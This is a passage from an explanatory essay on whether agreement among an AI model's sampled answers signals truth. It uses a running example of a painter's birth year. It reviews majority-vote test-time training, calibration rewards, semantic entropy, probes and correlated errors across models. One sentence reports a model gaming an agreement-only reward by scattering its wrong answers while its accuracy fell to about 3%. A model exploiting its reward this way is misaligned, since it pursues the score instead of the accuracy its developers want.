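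A smaller group shows what one adjustment does. Suppose eight guesses about the painter contain five of "1931", two of "1932" and one of "1930". In a simple version of the method that Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, analyse, the score of each answer a changes in proportion to

(n_a / G) × (r_a − f)

where n_a is the number of times the answer appears, G is the size of the group, r_a is the reward and f is the winner's share. The changes are +0.23 for "1931", −0.16 for "1932" and −0.08 for "1930". They would be the same if the painter had been born in 1928. Once all eight guesses agree, every change is zero and the model has nothing more to learn from the question.

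The method could reinforce abstention in the same way. If the program counted "I don't know" as an answer, that reply would win most votes on the plain question about the painter, where it makes up 70% of the replies. Training would then push the model towards abstaining every time, even though its forced guesses favour 1931.

Zuo and colleagues trained models on test questions without showing them the answers, then measured accuracy on the same questions. AIME and AMC are school mathematics competitions, MATH-500 contains competition-style problems, and GPQA covers graduate-level science.

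| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

The gains in mathematics are large for a method that trains without correct answers, but the science results are much weaker. Zuo and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on sets of questions it had not trained on, so it had not simply memorised its own votes.

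Suppose a model is sampled repeatedly on 100 questions, and its most common answer to each has a 50% share of the samples. That answer is right on 70 questions. On the other 30 it is wrong, and the right answer has a 10% share. A single sampled answer is then right 38% of the time on average. If training makes the model give its most common answer every time, accuracy rises to 70% and agreement rises to 100%.

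Agreement, however, rises from 50% to 100% on every question. Before training, agreement was 20 percentage points below the accuracy of the most common answer, and afterwards it is 30 points above. Wrong answers are now as unanimous as right ones, so agreement no longer helps distinguish them. In real training, the most common answer can also become more accurate. Zuo and colleagues found that a trained model could surpass the majority-vote accuracy of the original, which they attribute to the votes improving as the model learned.

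### How wrong answers become unanimous

Researchers soon showed that the method can fail. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that when a model is rewarded for matching its most probable answer, the probability of that answer approaches 1 as training proceeds, whether or not it is correct. The paper also reports an experiment in which performance collapsed under a majority-vote reward.

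Larger votes don't solve this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when a question has two possible answers, the underlying majority is right only if more than half of the model's answers are right. If a model is right 40% of the time on such a question, a vote among nine answers is right about 27% of the time, and a vote among 51 is right about 7% of the time. The larger vote does worse because it more reliably picks the model's usual answer, which here is wrong.

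Hwang and colleagues studied which answer wins when two are close at the start. They trained three models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as locked in once one option reached a probability of 95%. In the runs continued for 300 steps, 1,792 questions locked in and no other answer later overtook the winner. Their summary of work by Lin and colleagues describes an earlier stage, when only a minority of samples still give the right answer. After that stage, further training can almost never undo a wrong majority. The title of *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) refers to this kind of failure.

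The winner depends partly on chance. In Hwang and colleagues' simplest model, each answer has its own adjustable score, and the probability that the second-placed answer wins is approximately

P(Z > gap / (σ√η))

where Z is a standard normal variable, the gap is the initial difference between the two leading scores, η is the size of each training step and σ measures the accumulated randomness of the votes. In one simulated example, the second-placed answer wins 30% of the time. The formula implies that steps a quarter of the size would reduce this to about 15%, because random swings in the early votes would matter less.

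A real network is more complicated because its answers share parameters, so lowering the score of a third answer can also lower the score of one of the two leaders. Hwang and colleagues measured these connections before training and used them to simulate the training. Their simulation was better at predicting which answer would win than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes.

This counts against premise 2 as well as premise 4. If two copies of one model were trained on the same question with different random draws, each could come to give the same year every time, but a different year from the other copy. An archivist who saw only one copy would find 20 matching guesses and no sign that the original model had been nearly undecided.

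This is consistent with the gains in mathematics. Majority votes are useful when errors are scattered. Hwang and colleagues cite an analysis by Wilson and colleagues in which inconsistent errors on different questions cancel out when a model learns from many questions at once. Majority votes are riskiest on hard questions, where the most common answer is often wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a majority vote discards all the information in the samples about the other answers. Later methods filter out uncertain votes or weight votes by confidence, but according to the review in *MS-TTRL* (2026), most still depend on how often the model gives each answer.

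### Using correct answers to keep agreement informative

A developer who has correct answers for some questions can train a model so that its agreement becomes a better guide to accuracy. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, do this by rewarding right answers for agreeing with one another and wrong answers for disagreeing. The reward for each sampled answer is

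reward = Q + λ × [Qs + (1 − Q)(1 − s)]

where Q is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, s is the share of the other samples that agree with it, and λ sets the weight of the agreement term. Yu and colleagues raised λ from 0.8 to 1.2 during training and sampled eight answers per question.

The eight guesses about the painter show how this differs from a majority vote. The last two columns use λ = 1.

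| Guess | Majority-vote reward | New reward if 1931 is right | New reward if 1928 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1931" (five times) | 1 | 1.57 | 0.43 |
| "1932" (twice) | 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| "1930" (once) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both methods favour "1931" if it is the correct birth year. If the painter was born in 1928, the majority vote still rewards "1931", but the new method gives it the lowest reward of the three answers, which breaks up the agreement on the wrong year.

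The first term, Q, is essential. When Yu and colleagues trained a Llama model with only the agreement term, its accuracy fell to about 3% within 2,000 examples, because a model that is mostly wrong can earn that reward by making its wrong answers as varied as possible.

They trained three instruction-tuned models on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA and tested them on new questions from that set and three others. Each cell below gives the average calibration error and then the AUROC.

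| Model | Before training | Reward for correctness only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173, 0.75 | 0.186, 0.77 | 0.108, 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.259, 0.79 | 0.258, 0.78 | 0.111, 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201, 0.74 | 0.206, 0.75 | 0.130, 0.80 |

Rewarding correctness alone barely improved calibration. Adding the agreement term improved it in all three models, and their average accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the models trained only for correctness. The improvement held under four other ways of scoring agreement, with one small exception, so it doesn't seem to depend on a particular formula.

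The advantage over training a model to state its confidence in words was less consistent. For Mistral, the best such method had an average calibration error of 0.133 and an AUROC of 0.80, nearly the same as the new method's scores. But the model trained with that method had also started to abstain, declining 34.5% of the HotpotQA questions, and Yu and colleagues counted every abstention as a wrong answer.

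These calibration errors can't be compared with those of Nakkiran and colleagues, because Yu and colleagues define confidence as exp(−SE), where SE is the semantic entropy. For the painter's 20 forced guesses, this gives a confidence of about 0.60, although the share of guesses that were "1931" is 0.85. Yu and colleagues also measure accuracy over all the sampled answers, not just the most common one.

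An archive with enough documented painters could train an open model in this way and then use it on the rest. But when the model's preferred date for a new painter is wrong, no reward corrects it. Its guesses can vary only if something it learned from the documented cases helps it recognize the new case as doubtful. If the model confidently learned a wrong date from a mistaken source, it may not recognize the case as doubtful, and its guesses could still agree.

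## When samples agree on a wrong answer

Suppose the painter was born in 1928, but an exhibition catalogue misprinted the year as 1931 and dozens of websites copied it. A model trained on those websites could give "1931" in 17 of 20 forced guesses because most of its training text about the painter gives that year, which is also why it gets a famous painter's birth year right. Premise 4, that such a strongly believed answer is likely to be true, fails here, and drawing more samples won't reveal that.

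### What a score computed from samples leaves out

Answer concentration, contradiction checks and semantic entropy are all computed from the answers a model gives to a prompt. Let p be the model's probability distribution over answers, and let s = f(p) be any score computed from it. The painter's true birth year is not an input to f. If the same model received the same prompt in two worlds, one where the painter was born in 1931 and one where the year was 1928, p would be identical in both, and so would s. A small sample adds random error to the score, but the error has the same distribution in both worlds.

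The scores can still be useful, because the truth usually affects what people write and therefore what a model learns. A model that has read little about a painter tends to scatter its guesses, so over many questions its wrong answers often vary more than its right ones. Observing a score s then changes the odds of an error:

odds(wrong | s) = odds(wrong) × P(s | wrong) / P(s | right)

If a model's samples all agree on 60% of the questions it gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong, perfect agreement cuts the odds of an error to a third. If the two percentages are equal, perfect agreement leaves the odds unchanged. An agreement score can therefore detect errors only where samples disagree more often on questions the model gets wrong. Good calibration over a large set of questions shows that this holds on average, but it may not hold for particular kinds of question.

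### Errors that follow earlier errors

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied one such breakdown in long replies. Once a model writes a false statement, it generates the rest of the reply from text that includes that statement. If a biography wrongly says the painter was born in 1931, later sentences may give ages that fit this date and are also wrong.

Chakrabarti compared each model's next-token probabilities, p_M, with those of a stronger model, p_O, which he calls the oracle. The disagreement about a token x is

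δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

Averaged over tokens drawn from the weaker model, the squared disagreement splits into two parts:

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ]

The mean, E[δ], equals the cross-entropy between the two models minus the weaker model's own entropy. That entropy can be computed without the oracle, but it appears only in the mean. Chakrabarti concludes that no component of the variance can be computed from the weaker model alone. This is slightly too strong, because the variance of log p_M is one component and doesn't require an oracle, though calculating the whole variance does require p_O.

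Chakrabarti had Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters write long factual replies and checked their claims against the web. At the first unsupported claim, the model's entropy and its disagreement with the oracle rose together. The entropy then fell by half in less than one token, while the disagreement took three to five. Chakrabarti also compared the semantic entropy of the first unsupported claim in a run with that of the unsupported claims directly after it.

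| Model | Entropy, first claim | Entropy, following claims | Number of first claims | Number of following claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

Semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower on the following claims, although there were nearly four times as many. A fixed cut-off would therefore miss more of the later errors. The score did not fall to zero, although Chakrabarti calls it blind to these errors. The comparison also covers only unsupported claims, so measuring how well the score separates true claims from false ones would require the entropy of the supported claims too.

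Larger models made fewer errors, but an error raised their risk of making another by a larger factor. After a supported claim, the next claim was unsupported 74% of the time for the smallest model and 29% of the time for the 8B model. After an unsupported claim, that risk was 1.08 times as high for the smallest model and 1.71 times as high for the 8B model.

The oracle has a similar limitation. In the main analysis it was Qwen3-14B, a larger model from the same family. If both models had learned "1931" from the same websites, their probabilities would be similar and δ would be close to zero. Chakrabarti found similar patterns with DeepSeek-V3 as the oracle, but its training data could have included the same websites.

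An archivist can avoid some of these errors by asking for the birth year in a new conversation instead of after a biography that already gives one. This won't help if the model learned the wrong year in training.

### Common misconceptions

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. Models learn many of these misconceptions from human writing, so the questions are a hard test for any score based on agreement.

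In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7 and grouped them by meaning. Semantic entropy distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.58. It averaged 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, both so close to zero that the samples must usually have agreed, even when the model was wrong. In a comparison of four models, the AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.60, well below the average of 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues found on more ordinary questions.

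Asking a model to judge an answer was also unreliable. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.48 for Qwen2-7B in one test on TruthfulQA and 0.64 in another. On three ordinary sets covering school science, common sense and fact checking, it reached 0.93 to 0.95. The poor results therefore seem specific to misconceptions, and they don't imply that an archivist would generally get an AUROC of 0.58 for painters' birth years.

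Cho and colleagues obtained much better results from probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The probes had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.92, compared with 0.58 for semantic entropy. In the comparison of four models, the probes ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. The models' internal activity thus contained information about which answers were true, even when the samples showed little sign of it.

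The comparison favours the probes in two ways. Cho and colleagues trained them on answers labelled right or wrong, and tested them on answers supplied by the researchers rather than written by the model. They leave open whether the probes would work as well on a model's own replies. The probes also need labels from suitable questions. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on other datasets. Training on several datasets raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the instruction-tuned models.

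An archivist who has records for some of the painters could still try this approach, because it may need only a modest number of labels. For Qwen2-7B, a simple classifier had an AUROC of about 0.78 with 25 labelled answers and 0.91 with 400. But a probe doesn't check answers against the parish register either. It relies on true and false answers producing different activity inside the model, and a misprint repeated dozens of times in the training data may produce the same activity as a well-documented fact.

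### Confident errors about facts a model can state

A model can also be certain of a wrong answer when it has learned the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) first selected questions that a model answered correctly every time they asked. They then put each question in a different setting, such as a message from a child who wants help with a school project, and collected the wrong answers. They measured how certain the model was of each one, using semantic entropy and two scores based on token probabilities. For between 10 and 40% of the errors, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

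In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) repeated the search with more varied prompts. They counted a fact as known if a model answered correctly all six times, once without random sampling and five times with it. By this standard, three base models knew roughly 66% of the answers in TriviaQA and 32% of those in Natural Questions.

Changing the prompt made the models give wrong answers to 4 to 14% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. Even asking for accuracy could cause such errors. Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for truthful and meticulously accurate responses.

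Depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty, 9 to 43% of these errors were confident. Multiplying the lowest figures together, and then the highest, gives a rough estimate that models make confident errors on 0.4 to 6% of the facts they know. Such errors are therefore uncommon, but resampling the same prompt is a poor way to find them. Instruction tuning also made errors look more certain. About a fifth of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base version of Mistral and at least 0.9 in the tuned version.

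Simhi and colleagues tested whether the confident errors were just noise by comparing pairs of prompt settings. For each pair, they divided the number of confident errors that occurred in both settings by the number that occurred in either. On Natural Questions, with semantic entropy as the measure, this overlap averaged 13 to 27%, compared with 4 to 10% for random selections of errors. Confident errors therefore recurred more often than randomly selected ones, but most met the standard in only one of the two settings. A second wording would often have produced a different answer or less agreement.

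Both studies exclude, by design, false beliefs that a model holds because it never learned the truth. The example of the misprinted catalogue belongs in that category if no prompt can make the model say "1928".

### Errors that a new wording removes

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors by whether the model ever answers correctly when the wording, the instructions or the sampling settings are changed without adding information. It calls an error that one of these changes corrects a semantic illusion, and an error that survives all of them a confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues used "confabulation" for wrong answers that change from one random draw to the next, so "recoverable error" and "persistent error" are clearer terms here. In a persistent error, the model is wrong every time without expressing doubt, though its wrong answers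 may differ.

Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, with up to 30 paraphrases of each question. They used three instructions that asked only for an answer, then added a fourth that told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The table breaks down the questions that the models failed to answer correctly at first.

| Instructions | Persistent error | Recoverable error | Expressed doubt |
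|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| With an invitation to say "I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

When the models could say "I don't know", they did so at least once on nearly all the questions that had produced persistent errors. This suggests that a hedge can be a sign that no rewording of the question will produce the right answer. If so, the archivist should trust "1931" less because the model hedged before giving it.

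But we can't tell from the labels how often models hedge on questions they can answer. A question goes in the recoverable column if any reply is right, however many times the model says "I don't know", and in the last column if no reply is right and at least one is doubtful. The painter's question could belong in either column, depending on whether any wording produces the true year.

The results do show that resampling a single prompt misses the variation between wordings, which Cox and colleagues separate from the variation within each one. On the typical recoverable question, Gemma gave the right answer for only 17% of the paraphrases and Llama for 13%, so an archivist who chose one wording would probably get a wrong answer. Repeating that wording 20 more times would give a better estimate of how the model responds to it, but no information about the others.

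If each rewording had an independent 15% chance of producing the right answer, ten rewordings would produce it at least once about 80% of the time. Kim and colleagues found that labels based on about ten paraphrases mostly matched those based on all 30. They treat their count of persistent errors as an upper limit, since an untried wording might still succeed. Some recoveries could also be lucky guesses, because a single right answer counts as a recovery.

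Rewording a question is better at exposing false certainty than at correcting it. Suppose the correct year is 1928, but eight wordings produce "1931" and only two produce "1928". The archivist can see that the answer depends on the wording, but a majority vote still selects the wrong year.

Kim and colleagues also tested seven existing detectors based on uncertainty. With answer-only instructions, the detectors missed about 34% of persistent errors and 36% of recoverable ones. When the instructions included an invitation to say "I don't know", they missed 50% of the persistent errors that remained. That figure is uncertain because few such errors were left and the detectors differed widely. On average, methods in this group corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they detected, but only 2 to 4% of the persistent ones.

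Methods that supplied outside knowledge did better because they gave the model information it lacked, but they corrected only about 20% of persistent errors. For the misprinted birth year, supplying outside knowledge would mean showing the model the parish register.

### When different models make the same mistake

Another way to check an answer is to ask a different model. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues looked at questions that two models both knew the answers to but at least one got wrong when the prompt changed. Both models were wrong on only 9 to 16% of these questions. This suggests that a second model would often expose an error of this kind.

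The results are less encouraging for questions the models haven't mastered. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. One of its datasets covered 71 models and questions with three wrong options, so random choices would match a third of the time. The actual rate was substantially higher, and for two Llama models, one built on the other, it was 97%. Pairs of models agreed more on wrong answers when they came from the same developer or were more accurate. The more accurate models may agree more because they fail mostly on questions with a particularly tempting wrong option.

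*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote didn't show which one. Without an answer key, a supervisor would also struggle to identify the best single model, so the vote might still be better than picking a model at random.

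These figures don't show whether each model would repeat its mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) addresses this by measuring agreement within each model as well as between models. It compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult GPQA science questions. All four models were wrong on six of the questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, that answer made up about 85% of GPT-4.1's samples and 78% of the Claude model's on average.

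Shared wrong answers were more common than expected from each model's overall pattern of wrong choices. The difference was statistically significant for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not for Claude Opus 4.7. The sample is small, but it shows that two models from different companies can repeatedly give the same wrong answer. If an archivist gets the same guess 17 times from each of two models, that guess could still be wrong.

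Almost every model tends to choose certain wrong options, so a high rate of shared errors doesn't prove that two particular models are unusually alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by considering how often the other models' wrong answers match on the same question. It takes five answers from each model and compares every answer from one with every answer from the other. If the painter was born in 1928, and one model answers "1931" four times and the other three times, 12 of the 25 pairings match on that wrong year.

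Most of this research used multiple-choice questions, which offer few wrong answers. Two models are much less likely to give the same wrong birth year for a painter by chance. If both answer "1931", they probably learned the correct date, learned the same misprint or have the same default answer. Asking each model about invented painters could help rule out the default answer, but not the misprint.

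The archivist should also question the models separately. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, had six models exchange answers over five rounds. Without safeguards, the estimated reproduction number for false claims was 1.08, just high enough for them to keep spreading. Such agreement may come from one model's error, so treating the six models' answers as independent would greatly overstate the evidence.

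### A worked example

Agreement after a hedge is weaker evidence of knowledge if the model's guesses also agree often when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose the archivist has 1,000 painters for whom the model said "I don't know". The model has learned the correct birth year for 30% of them, and its forced guesses concentrate on that year in 80% of those cases. For the other painters, its guesses concentrate on a single year 25% of the time.

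| | Painters | Concentrated guesses | Scattered guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| Unknown | 700 | 175 | 525 |
| Total | 1,000 | 415 | 585 |

Of the 415 painters with concentrated guesses, 240 are known cases. The probability that a concentrated guess reflects knowledge is therefore

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.25) = 0.58

Agreement nearly doubles the probability from 30%, but the archivist would still take a large risk by entering every agreed date. Scattered guesses are more informative, since only 60 of those 585 painters, or about 10%, are known cases.

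Now suppose the guesses also concentrate in half of the unknown cases, perhaps because of default answers, copied misprints or training that rewards agreement. That adds up to 350 cases of concentrated guesses without knowledge, and the probability falls to 240/590, or 0.41. The archivist couldn't detect this change from any individual set of guesses, because 17 out of 20 looks the same in both situations.

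| Unknown cases with concentrated guesses | Probability that a concentrated guess reflects knowledge |
|---|---|
| 6% | 85% |
| 25% | 58% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 80% | 30% |

Agreement would justify 85% confidence only if no more than about 6% of the unknown cases had concentrated guesses. If 80% of them did, agreement would be equally common in known and unknown cases, and the probability would stay at its starting value of 30%. These are probabilities that the model knows the answer. Its accuracy could be slightly higher because it may guess correctly by luck when it doesn't know. If 10% of the 175 concentrated guesses in the unknown cases were right, about 62% of all concentrated guesses would be right.

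Further checks help only to the extent that they separate known cases from unknown ones. Starting from the 58%, suppose the agreed year stays the same across ten rewordings of the question in 90% of the known cases and half of the unknown ones. That leaves 216 known cases and about 88 unknown ones, so the probability rises to 71%. If a second model gives the same year for 85% of the remaining known cases and 20% of the unknown ones, the probability rises to 91%. But if both models learned from the same websites and agree on 80% of the unknown cases, the same agreement raises it only to 72%.

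The archivist could estimate these percentages from painters with documented dates, if those painters resemble the undocumented ones. Using invented painters would give too low a figure for the undocumented ones, because no catalogue has misprinted an invented painter's birth year.
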